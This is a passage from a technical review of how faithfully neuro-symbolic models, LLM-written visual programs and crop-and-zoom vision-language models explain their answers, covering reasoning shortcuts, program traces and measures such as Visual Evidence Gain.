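The extra questions have to rule out the wrong readings, though. In an example from the 2026 overview, a network learns digits from two pictured sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Asking which digit is larger removes some shortcuts, but the network can still read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead. The network could then still swap 4 with 5, because sums and products don't depend on order, although they state that only the correct reading survives. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit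 does leave only the correct reading. In a similar experiment in the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues found digit F1 scores of about 0 after training on sums alone, and between 98.3 and 99.8 after training on sums and products.

Concept labels are more direct but take a lot of work to collect. In the red-or-metal example, labelling one of the three "yes" combinations reduces the 27 mappings to 9, labelling two leaves 3, and labelling all three leaves 1. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case a flexible network can fit the labelled ones and still get the rest wrong.

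A reconstruction penalty, which requires no labels, trains the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts, so that two different kinds of object can't share one description. This reduces the 27 mappings to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. It rules out the mapping that calls everything "only red", but not the one that swaps red and metal, because a consistently wrong name carries as much information as the right one. In this example, labelling two combinations is then enough to identify the correct mapping. The penalty is much harder to use for photographs, since rebuilding a pedestrian means separating the person from the street behind.

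Processing each digit separately limits what a network can confuse. If a network reads both digits of a sum at once, it can swap them without changing the total. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on all possible pairs of digits, and between 82.9 and 100 percent of the networks learned a shortcut. When the same network processed each digit separately, none did.

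That result depended on training with all 100 pairs. When training included only 16 of them, each with two even digits or two odd ones, the three systems had F1 scores of 85.1 to 99.3 for the sums but at most 0.3 for the digits, even with separate processing. Adding labels, reconstruction and a penalty that encourages the network to use all its concepts raised the digit scores to 96.2 and 98.5 for two of the systems, but only to 47.2 for the third, Semantic Loss.

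Separating objects also doesn't separate the properties of one object, because its colour and material occupy the same part of the picture. Cropping therefore can't make the report of "red" depend only on whether the object is red, and the report of "metal" only on whether it is metal. That restriction would leave just one of the 27 mappings.

The last approach leaves the shortcuts in place and shows where the network's concepts are unreliable. The method *bears* trains several recognition networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to learn different concepts while still answering correctly. One may label a shiny blue ball "red" and another may label it "metal". Their averaged prediction is then uncertain about both properties, which warns the reader and shows an engineer which labels to collect. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence that a concept is reliable, since they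 may all have learned the same shortcut.

A single network often can't express this kind of doubt. Many systems treat the concepts as independent to save computation, so the probability that an object is neither red nor metal is

p(neither) = (1 − p(red)) × (1 − p(metal))

The network can give "yes" a probability of 1 only if this product is 0, so it must give red or metal a probability of 1. It cannot represent certainty that one of them is present while leaving open which one. Its confidence in "red" may therefore reflect only its confidence in the answer.

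### Checking the rules before training

Shortcuts depend largely on the rules and the training examples, so engineers can look for them before training. The obvious check is whether two concepts could be swapped without making any training answer wrong. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts.

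Their counterexample has three symbols that should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require only that the second be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, with 2 wrapping round to 0. The readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 therefore also satisfy the rules, but swapping any two meanings breaks a rule. An engineer who tested every pair of symbols for confusion would find nothing wrong, although two of the three valid readings are shortcuts. In this example, fixing the meaning of one symbol fixes the others.

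Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for every alternative reading and another that adds constraints until no alternative remains. The search can become infeasible for large rule sets because the problem is coNP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. The search also requires someone to write down the intended meanings and all the rules.

The main analysis considers only one-to-one mappings, in which no two symbols share a meaning. Real networks don't have to follow this restriction. MNIST-Half, a task with handwritten digits from 0 to 4, uses only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The correct reading is the only one-to-one mapping that fits all four. If two digits may share a reading, two incorrect mappings also fit. One of them reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

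Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, used this task to test a new training method. The method writes the rules as a matrix and gives each possible reading of a pair of digits its own entry, so training can correct the specific predictions that break a rule. They then added sums to see whether digit accuracy improved. The second column below gives the number of readings that fit the sums.

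| Sums in training | Readings | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| Adding all three | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

With the original sums, 41.1 percent is about what a network would score if it read only 0 and 1 correctly, as it would under either shortcut. In the next row, training also includes 0 + 2 = 2, which fixes the meaning of 2, and the original sums then fix 3 and 4. No shortcut is left, but the matrix method still misread almost a third of the digits. The theory applies to networks that fit the answers perfectly, and training may not find one. DeepProbLog is the extreme case. It must have misread even 0, which the first sum determines, so its low score reflects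 failed training rather than a reasoning shortcut.

How the engineer writes the rules matters too. The version of NeurASP in the table received a list of the accepted digit pairs, such as 2 and 3 for a sum of 5. With ordinary addition instead, its accuracy after the first extra sum was only 41.1 percent. The matrix rules that Takemura and Inoue print also accept a sum of 5 only for the reading "2 and 3", which comes close to labelling the digits. So some of the improvement may come from more informative rules rather than the new training method.

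Takemura and Inoue also tested a rule that a network can satisfy without learning anything from it. Training included no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. Semantic Loss did this in every test case and recognised none of the sixes. The matrix method recognised 92.3 percent of them, but only 42.4 percent on a second collection of handwritten digits. They say their findings still need testing on real-world images.

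### How far the theory explains module networks

The theory fits the Sum-count network of Subramanian and colleagues fairly well. The network's later steps are fixed, so only modules such as `find` and `filter` can learn the wrong thing. The collapsed network from the black-dogs example is one such reasoning shortcut. The theory also covers TbD-net's "cube" module, because a mapping that is wrong only on combinations missing from training still counts as a shortcut.

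But the theory assumes that a concept has one meaning for a given picture, whatever the question is. NS-VQA meets this condition because its table doesn't depend on the question. In many module networks, however, `find[dogs]` can select black dogs for one question and all dogs for another. Adding the question "How many dogs are there?" then doesn't constrain what the module selects in the black-dogs question, so the number of possible mappings doesn't shrink as it did in the table for red and metal. The penalty of Gupta and colleagues may have worked so well because it makes a shared step consistent across questions, which restores the condition that makes varied questions useful.

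A network that also learns its reasoning steps has more ways to be wrong and still answer correctly. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the rules or both are wrong but the answers are right. Suppose the red-or-metal network also has to learn how to combine its two properties. It could output "red" for everything that isn't red, output "metal" for everything that isn't metal, and learn the rule "not both", and every answer would be correct. Allowing any rule raises the number of solutions from 27 to 216, although some of these only rename the concepts. Labelling the concepts no longer solves the problem, because a network can get every concept right and still learn the wrong rule. The bypassing network described earlier, which had perfect boxes, has the same fault.

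The theory's other assumptions are harder to satisfy with photographs. The theory requires the listed concepts to include everything that matters to the answer. That is possible for CLEVR's generated scenes, but nobody can list every property that a question about a street photograph might involve. The counting results also require the picture to determine each concept, which may not hold when a dog is half hidden behind a sofa. They further require each combination of concepts to determine one answer, which may not hold if people disagree about whether to call a maroon car red.

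The count also rests on the assumption that the network can learn any mapping, and it does not show which one training will favour. A real network may find it easier to detect red lights than to detect "red light or pedestrian". Many vision networks are also pretrained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, which probably teaches them to separate common colours and shapes before they learn the task. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, but they cite recent evidence that such models still miss some basic visual concepts. They also note that shortcuts occur in many benchmarks, but that their frequency in real applications is hard to estimate. For photographs, a count above 1 is therefore a reason to check the concepts against labels, but it does not measure how likely they are to be wrong.

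## Programs written by language models, from 2022

NS-VQA answered questions by running ordinary code on a table of objects, but its developers had to train both the network that wrote the programs and the network that filled in the table. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) avoided this training with VisProg, a system in which a large language model writes the program and existing vision models carry out the steps.

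For GQA, the language model GPT-3 receives some 20 questions with hand-written programs, followed by the new question, and continues the pattern. It never receives the image. An interpreter then runs the program line by line and stores each result under a name that later lines can use. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, ran VisProg with newer models and printed a short example, in which the question asks for the material of a large door. Slightly shortened, the program is:

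| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| `BOX0 = LOC('large door')` | An object detector looks for a large door and returns a box. |
| `IMAGE0 = CROP(BOX0)` | Ordinary code cuts that part out of the photograph. |
| `ANSWER0 = VQA(IMAGE0, 'What kind of material is used to make the large door?')` | A question-answering model answers from the crop. |
| `RESULT(ANSWER0)` | The program returns the answer. |

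The answer was "glass", but the door is wooden.

Every VisProg module also draws a summary of its inputs and output, and the interpreter joins these into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. For the door, the rationale would show the photograph with a box, the crop and the word "glass". Rewording an instruction after inspecting its rationale often fixed a failure, for example by replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". Rewording raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 75.7 on a task of tagging objects and people, and accuracy from 59.8 to 66.4 percent on image editing. Nobody reworded instructions without seeing the rationales, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

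### What running the program guarantees

ViperGPT (2023) uses ordinary Python instead of VisProg's own format. Its language model, Codex, receives a list of functions with descriptions and examples, and writes a program for each question. One example question is how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair. The program finds and counts the muffins and the children, then divides. The display shows 8 muffins, 2 children and the answer 4.

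The program for the black-dogs question would look much like the one for black cats in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023). `find('dog')` returns a list of image patches, `verify_property('dog', 'black')` checks each patch, and `len` counts the ones that pass.

These programs can't produce either the collapsed or the bypassing network from the black-dogs example. The detector behind `find` receives the word "dog" but not "black", and it learned to locate objects before anyone connected it to a colour check, so it can't do that check in advance. `len` has no access to the image, so it returns 2 only if the list contains two patches. If someone deletes one of the two patches and reruns the last line, the answer is always 1.

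*ViperGPT* says this approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The claim is correct for the dependence question and the program question if the program runs to the end and the system returns its result, because the displayed steps then ran and produced the answer. The naming question remains open for each vision model, because a detector can run and still return incorrect boxes.

According to *PropTest* (2024), when the code contains an error, these systems can fall back on an end-to-end model, which answers directly from the image and the question. In *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that with programs by CodeLlama-7B, a small open language model, average accuracy on three datasets was 35.1 percent without a fallback and 48.6 percent with one. Since the fallback answers only when a program crashes, roughly 13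 of every 100 questions got a correct answer from a model that followed no program. Showing the crashed program next to such an answer would be misleading.

The final answer can also depend on steps that come after the program runs. VisProg's best score on GQA, 50.5 percent, came from a majority vote among five runs with different example programs in the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, Khandelwal and colleagues had a language model pick the option most similar to the program's output. A complete trace would have to include the vote or the matching step.

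Because the modules run one at a time, engineers can also disable them one at a time. ViperGPT measures how much performance falls when each module is replaced with a default that carries no information, such as a `find` that always returns the whole image. On RefCOCO, a dataset in which the system has to locate an object from a description, vision modules and Python operations were about equally important. The paper proposes this method for finding which modules cause errors, since there were no labels for intermediate outputs. But a large drop only shows that programs depend on a module. Disabling a detector could cause a large drop whether it is nearly always right or often wrong, so someone still has to check the outputs to locate the errors.

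### What remains hidden

The door program's trace shows that "glass" came from the third line, but not why. The question-answering model gave "glass" a probability of 0.318 and "wood" 0.317, and the program stored only the more probable answer. Recording both probabilities would still not explain them, because nobody can read the neural network that produced them.

The language model's choice of program is just as opaque. In one ViperGPT example, the request is for the car in the correct lane. Codex wrote code that picks a car on the right of the image when a comment said the photograph was taken in the US, and on the left when the comment said the UK. A reader can compare the two prompts and see which rule each program applies, but not how the language model arrived at that rule. Khandelwal and colleagues also note that a program can return a fixed piece of text that the language model wrote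 into it. The image then has no influence on the answer, although a reader can see this from the code.

A program can also pass nearly the whole question to one model. The door program does this in its third line, and the lines before it only narrow down the picture. Its trace is accurate but explains little, like the traces of the text programs from 2020 that consisted only of `extract-answer`.

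Direct counts of such programs are scarce, but the training data of Wan and colleagues from 2025 gives a rough idea. They sorted VisProg programs by the number of calls to vision models. In their formulation, every program calls the question-answering model at least once, so a program with a single call must ask that model one question about an entire image. Their GQA data contained 70,000 programs with up to four calls, of which 15,000, or 21 percent, apparently made only one, though the round numbers suggest that the researchers sampled the programs. For NLVR2, the share was 13 percent (9,681 of 76,267). These shares exclude programs like the door program, which makes two calls.

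In ViperGPT, the function `simple_query` puts a question to a general model. Wan, Kang and colleagues (2023) report in *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* that it accounts for 63.5 percent of calls to three vision functions on GQA. Many of those calls may concern a small part of the question, such as the colour of one object. Still, further training the model for `simple_query` alone raised accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 6.5 points for all three functions.

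Khandelwal and colleagues asked how much of ViperGPT's performance comes from BLIP-2, the model behind `simple_query`. The original ViperGPT used a different selection of modules for each dataset. When they gave it the same full set everywhere, its average advantage over BLIP-2 alone went from 8.7 percent to −0.8 percent. They then removed modules:

| Version of ViperGPT | Open answers | Multiple choice |
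|---|---|---|
| All modules | 100% | 100% |
| Only BLIP-2 | 95% | 122% |
| Everything except BLIP-2 | 84% | 87% |

The percentages are relative to the full system. With BLIP-2 as the only module, programs often called it in a single step, and accuracy fell very little. This shows that the other modules add little accuracy on these benchmarks, though the full system's programs may still use them.

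The 84 percent in the last row is less certain, because a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Under the datasets' own scoring rules, the system without BLIP-2 kept less than half of the full system's performance. Its score on OK-VQA, where questions require outside knowledge, fell from 37.2 to 7.7 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues checked the language model's judgments by hand and found them right in 93 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the scoring rules, but the answers they checked came from the full ViperGPT and other systems, not the version without BLIP-2.

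### Where the errors come from

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 visual rationales for each of VisProg's tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest source of error and affected 16 percent of the examples. On NLVR2, the largest source of error was the question-answering model, and they estimated that a better model could raise performance by up to 24 percent.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *VDebugger*, attributed 58 percent of errors to program logic. In one example, the question is whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The program correctly collects two different colours, but its last line returns "yes". The researchers trained one model to find the faulty line, using a record of every variable's value, and another to rewrite it. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2 points.

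In 2025 Wan and colleagues inspected 100 VisProg examples from each of GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images, a third set of questions about photographs. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. The most likely reason for the difference from earlier results is that language models had become better at writing code. Wan and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which is far more capable than GPT-3 or the small CodeLlama models used in most of the VDebugger experiments. VisProg's short list of modules also allows fewer mistakes than unrestricted Python.

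The two kinds of error can be hard to separate, however. The vision-language model InternVL1.5 answered 63.2 percent of GQA questions correctly on its own, but VisProg answered only 56.3 percent correctly with the same model as its question-answering module. One possible explanation is that a program can crop away surroundings that the model needs. Someone inspecting the trace may then record a vision error even though the program chose the crop. Another is that InternVL1.5 had already trained on GQA, as the 2023 distillation study notes, so it may be better at whole questions of that kind.

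Wan and colleagues responded to the vision errors by training the vision models on final answers. This brings back the problem of all-or-nothing choices that Stack-NMN had to solve, because VisProg normally keeps only the detector's best box and the top answer. They therefore calculate the probability of each intermediate answer from all the candidate boxes:

p(answer) = Σₖ p(box k) × p(answer | crop k)

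They combine these probabilities according to the program's logic and train the models to make the correct final answer more likely. This training raised VisProg's accuracy on GQA from 51.0 to 54.7 percent with BLIP, an older question-answering model.

In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a laptop or a chair is made of plastic, and the right answer is "yes". Before training, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop. After training, it correctly gave "yes" a probability of 0.99. But this question has the same structure as "red or metal" in the discussion of reasoning shortcuts, so the training signal alone doesn't determine which object the model should call plastic. When Wan and colleagues inspected examples again after training, they found 6 fewer vision errors per hundred on GQA, 7 fewer on NLVR2 and 24 fewer on Open Images. They classified only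 the causes of wrong answers, so their analysis could not reveal shortcuts behind right ones.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Panagopoulou and colleagues had two experienced Python programmers grade 100 programs by CodeLlama-7B that had answered GQA questions correctly. According to the abstract, 33 percent of the programs were incorrect. In the detailed results, however, 77 percent were fully correct and 23 percent had some fault, including 14 percent that were completely incorrect and another 4 percent that were irrelevant to the question.

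These traces are faithful because the flawed programs did produce the answers, so the graders could find the flaws by reading the code. The skier program would be right whenever the jackets happened to match, and a reader could tell from its last line when it would fail. But the grades cover only the code, so a sound program would pass even if its detector missed one dog and counted a cat as a dog, leaving the total correct.

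Panagopoulou and colleagues test programs automatically on generated images to catch bad ones. A language model writes image descriptions, each with the answer a correct program should give. The system picks five that cover different answers and scenes, and an image generator draws them. Each candidate program runs on all five images, and the system uses the one that gets the most right. For CodeLlama-7B, choosing among five programs this way raised GQA accuracy from 36.0 to 49.3 percent, and the share of right answers that came from fully correct programs rose from 77 to 86 percent. Human annotators judged only 75 percent of the tests correct, and the faulty ones often had an image that lacked an object. The tests can still expose a program that got one answer right by luck, because it will probably fail on another image.

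### Steps that no interpreter runs

Running several large models for each question is slow, so researchers began to train single models to write similar steps. *Visual Program Distillation*, a 2024 paper, starts from programs that reach the right answer and trains a vision-language model on their reasoning steps. The error rate for CodeLlama-7B suggests that quite a few programs selected by their answers alone have faulty logic. In *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) do more than check the answer before turning each block of code into a written step. They run the block, test its logic and check the vision results against other models.

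*Visually Interpretable Subtask Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2025) introduces VISTAR, a model that writes steps that look like a program but runs none of them. For a question about coffee tables to the right of a grey rug, its training text begins with `select(rug)`, followed by the word "rug" and four numbers for the corners of a box. Next come a filter for grey, a search for coffee tables to the right, and the answer "no". The same network generates the operation, the box and the answer as text, one after another, without running a detector for `select`.

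Cheng and colleagues also started from the correct answer when making its training examples. They gave a language model GQA's programs, object annotations and correct answers, and had it fill in the intermediate results. They discarded examples that didn't end in the correct answer. The 249,000 examples used for training therefore show steps that fit a known answer. One example in the paper finds a garland, then a curtain, and then gives the name of a couch that neither step returned. The printed version may leave out a step. As printed, though, the program would have made an interpreter stop with an error, while a language model can continue writing.

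VISTAR answered 65.1 percent of GQA test questions correctly, compared with 64.0 percent for NVILA-8B, the model it started from. Cheng and colleagues then evaluated the written steps in two ways.

The first measure is box overlap, the score Subramanian and colleagues used to match boxes. It uses the box from the last step, for questions whose answer is an object, and is averaged over correct answers only. VISTAR scored 48 percent, and a version trained without boxes, which had to supply one when prompted separately, scored 44 percent. So training with boxes makes the boxes somewhat better. But the version trained without boxes is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show whether VISTAR uses the boxes it has written to reach its answer.

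The second measure, operation-answer consistency, measures whether the steps are right when the answer is right and wrong when the answer is wrong. People checked about 300 examples and found that 85.2 percent of the correct answers came with correct operations and intermediate results. The rest had an error in the steps, such as a nightstand in place of a table, or one bus marked where there were two. Consistency, as judged by GPT-4-turbo, fell when Cheng and colleagues trained a version without intermediate answers.

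High consistency would be expected whether or not the steps produced the answer. Suppose a model works out the answer "2" to the black-dogs question as soon as it has processed the image, before writing out two boxes and the number 2. On a clear photograph, the boxes and the answer will both be right, and on a dark one both will probably be wrong. They agree because they depend on the same perception, and training on examples in which the steps and the answer always agree strengthens this agreement.

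The operations also depend largely on the question's wording. GPT-4-turbo rated 98.5 percent of VISTAR's operations as correct on a sample where only 64.8 percent of the answers were correct, so a correct list of operations is weak evidence that the rest of the reasoning worked.

The difference from an executed program lies in what the last step receives:

- Executed program: answer = g(stored results)
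- Written steps: answer = f(image, question, written steps)

In the black-dogs program, g is `len`, which receives only the list of patches. In VISTAR, f is a large network that can still use the image and the question when it writes the answer, so it has a bypass path around every step. The network may well rely on the steps, since they come first and the last one often contains the answer. But if someone deletes one of the two boxes from its text and lets it continue, the design doesn't force the answer to change to 1. Only experiments that edit the written steps can show whether the answer changes.

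## Image crops in vision-language reasoning, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on models whose reasoning steps include images. In crop-and-zoom reasoning, also called "thinking with images", a vision-language model can request enlarged parts of an image while it works on a question. Suppose a wide photograph of a park contains two black dogs, each only a few dozen pixels across. The model writes that it should check the area near the bench and gives the four coordinates of a box. Ordinary software crops the image to that box, enlarges the crop and adds it to the model's input. The model then requests another crop or answers. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, credit OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with introducing the practice at industrial scale.

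A crop looks much like a module's attention map, since both mark a part of the image as the place where the system is looking. But in most TbD-net modules the map suppresses the rest of the image, whereas a crop takes nothing away. The original image, the question and all the earlier text stay in the input, and the answer can depend on any of them:

answer = f(image, question, written steps, crops)

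The model has access to the full image, so it can answer without relying on any crop, much as the flexible count module of 2020 could use box features to bypass `find`. If the crop shows an empty lawn, the model can still count the dogs in the original photograph.

### Wrong crops and wrong sentences

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, researchers from Wuhan University and ByteDance measured how much the answers of two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, depend on their crops. Their main test was V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs, such as the material of a glove. They defined two effects, both as changes in accuracy:

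visual effect = accuracy(wrong crops, original text) − accuracy(original crops, original text)

textual effect = accuracy(original crops, altered text) − accuracy(original crops, original text)

Each wrong crop was made by moving and resizing the model's box at random until it barely overlapped the original. GPT-4o altered the text by inserting one mistake that favoured a wrong option, for example by changing an object's colour wherever the text mentioned it.

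On V*, wrong crops lowered DeepEyes' accuracy by 1.05 points (a net loss of 2 questions), and mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.09 points (25 questions). Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy fell by 1.64 and 8.20 points, respectively. Wrong crops had no statistically significant effect on either model, on V* or on HR-Bench, a similar benchmark with even larger images. Replacing the crops with random noise made just as little difference.

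But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the altered text supports a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually just shows another part of the scene. A crop of a similar glove in the wrong material would be a closer counterpart to the altered text.

Keeping the text fixed can also keep the answer the same when the crop is removed. If the model has already written "the glove in the crop is rubber", it can answer from that sentence without the crop, even though the crop affected the answer through the text. A small visual effect therefore shows only that the answer hardly depends on the crop once the text is in place, not that the model ignored the crop.

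### What the crops contain

The same researchers had GPT-4o score the crops for relevance and sufficiency. Relevance is the share of runs in which the crops support the model's answer. Sufficiency is the share in which GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crops and their positions alone. On V*, DeepEyes answered 89.0 percent of the questions correctly, but its relevance was 50.0 percent and its sufficiency 59.4 percent. Pixel-Reasoner's relevance was 26.2 percent and its sufficiency 41.0 percent. People who annotated the same runs agreed with GPT-4o about 90 percent of the time.

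Some of the shortfall is harmless. DeepEyes' relevance was 75.7 percent for questions about one object but 10.5 percent for questions about where two objects are relative to each other. It usually makes a single crop, which covers less than 1 percent of the image on average, so both objects rarely fit. If a model enlarges one object and finds the other in the original image, its approach is reasonable, and its trace is incomplete rather than misleading.

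*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a more lenient standard, under which a run passes if at least one crop clearly shows any object the question mentions. Even so, only 57 percent of DeepEyes' correct runs on V* passed, and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's.

Like module-wise faithfulness, these scores can identify a crop that could not have supported the answer. They can't show that the model used a good crop, because it may enlarge the correct glove and then answer from the original image.

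### Paths from image to answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, try to separate these possibilities in six open models. They start with a diagram of three routes to an answer. The image and the question can lead to the answer directly, as in a model without a crop tool. They can also lead the model to request a crop, and the returned picture can then influence the answer. Or the request itself can influence the answer, whatever picture comes back. For instance, writing that it is time to zoom in on the white helmet may make the answer "white" more likely. A displayed crop helps explain an answer only if the returned picture influenced that answer.

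They then intervene at three levels. They change the policy, meaning the model's overall way of working, by turning the crop tool on or off. They change the trajectory, meaning one complete run, by corrupting every crop the model receives. They change a single step by exchanging one crop and holding everything before it fixed.

In the trajectory test, each replacement crop has the same shape as the requested one but comes from a random place in the same photograph. The model receives it during the run, so it writes all its later text after the wrong crop. Wang and colleagues chose this over replaying finished runs with the text fixed because the original text would leak information from the original crops.

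The table shows accuracy on V* in percent. The last column is from another run, in which a model had to answer immediately once it had used up its calls.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 |
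| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |

Random crops made no difference to DeepEyes, even without fixed text that could have preserved its answers. This confirms the earlier result. Thyme's result is much weaker evidence because the model requested a crop on only about one in ten questions, which left few crops to replace.

Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 60.7. These models often wrote that the picture did not match their request, and tried again. Mini-o3's average calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and 84.8 percent of its runs reached the limit of 12. Runs that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When the models were forced to answer, the drop shrank to 18.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only to 51.2 for Mini-o3.

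These drops don't measure how much information the real crops supply. With no crops, Mini-o3 scored 82.3 percent, only 5.5 points less than with real ones. With random crops and a forced answer, it scored 36.6 percent. Most of the loss with random crops therefore seems to come from wrong pictures disrupting the model's work, rather than from the lack of useful ones. The answers depend on the crops in that bad crops can ruin them, but this doesn't show that good crops are usually the reason for a correct answer.

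Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent when every crop it requested came back black, about twice its score with random crops. A plausible picture of the wrong place is harder to dismiss than a blank one. In one printed example, the model treated the blank picture as a technical fault, described the glove from the original photograph and chose the right material.

### Visual Evidence Gain

The test of a single step shows more directly what one crop contributes. Wang and colleagues stop a run just before a crop comes back. They insert either the real crop or a random one, add the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probability of each answer option. Their measure, the gap g, is the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) compares what the two crops do to this gap:

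VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

Suppose the gap is 0.2 before the call, 0.9 after the real crop and 0.6 after a random one. The gap grows by 0.7 with the real crop and by 0.4 with the random one, so what the real crop shows accounts for only 0.3 of the increase. The text and the request are identical in both versions, so the subtraction removes any effect of the request itself.

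| Model | Change with real crop | Change with random crop | VEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

These are averages over all calls on V*. DeepEyes' gap grows a lot after a crop, but an irrelevant crop produces 87 percent of the same growth. Comparing the model's probabilities before and after a crop therefore doesn't show that the growth comes from what is in the picture.

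For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average combines two groups of calls with very different results. Before 64 percent of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, so a crop could add almost nothing. On the remaining calls, the average VEG was 0.55, a very large effect. When the answer was not yet settled, what the crop showed often decided it, though not always for the better. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the average VEG was −0.20.

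VEG measures only a crop's immediate effect on the answer. A crop could also change the text the model writes next, and that text could change a later request or the final answer. VEG would miss these indirect effects.

### Sorting the runs

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the runs into four groups. One group contains the runs that requested no crop. A run is "Calling Without Looking" if the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or if every crop had a VEG below 0.01. Of the rest, a run is "Looking Without Planning" if it kept requesting crops after the gap had passed 0.95, or if it reached the call limit. The remaining runs are "Calibrated".

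| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Calibrated | Looking Without Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 24.1% | 4.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 45.0% | 9.9% |

By this measure, 72.8 percent of DeepEyes' runs and 34.6 percent of Mini-o3's called the tool without using what it returned. The group's name suggests a worse failure than its definition requires. According to the counts of individual calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the first crop in about 56 of DeepEyes' 139 runs in this group, 39 of Mini-o3's 66, and 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135. In those runs the answer was more or less settled before the crop arrived, so the crop doesn't explain it. But the model may still have processed the picture, because a crop that merely confirms an answer doesn't affect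 VEG.

The definition also has a smaller flaw. A crop that pushes the model towards a wrong answer has a negative VEG, so a run with only such crops is classed as "Calling Without Looking" even though the crops clearly had an effect. This can't matter much for DeepEyes, because only about 5 percent of its calls were noticeably harmful.

An independent check supports the grouping. The text before the call already stated the final answer in about 58 percent of the runs in this group, compared with about 28 percent of the calibrated runs.

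Most of the accuracy gained from the tool came from the calibrated runs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they contributed 7.6 points, but the other groups lost a little, so the total gain was 6.9. For Mini-o3, they contributed 3.3 of 5.5 points. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so the calibrated group selects runs in which a crop helped.

### Models that never receive their crops

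Shao and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 example runs with tool calls. One version received the returned images as usual. The other wrote the same kind of request, with its reasoning and coordinates, but in both training and the test it received only a short notice, in place of the image, that the image output had been skipped.

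| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with returned images | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with the placeholder | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| No tool training, answers directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |

The two trained versions were about equally accurate, so the returned images were not necessary for this accuracy. Shao and colleagues go further and argue that the benefit of tool use comes from the text of the request, because it already specifies where to look and what to look for.

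Shao and colleagues' own controls make that harder to accept. The original model, answering directly, did better than either trained version, so there was little benefit to attribute to the text. In a smaller experiment on three benchmarks, the placeholder version averaged 73.1 percent. Removing the code with the coordinates lowered this to 66.3 percent, and removing the reasoning lowered it to 61.8 percent, which fits the argument. But removing both lowered it only to 71.6 percent, and on V* that version did better than the one with the full text. They explain that a model trained on empty steps falls back on answering directly. That is plausible, but it would mean the full text added only 1.5 points on average.

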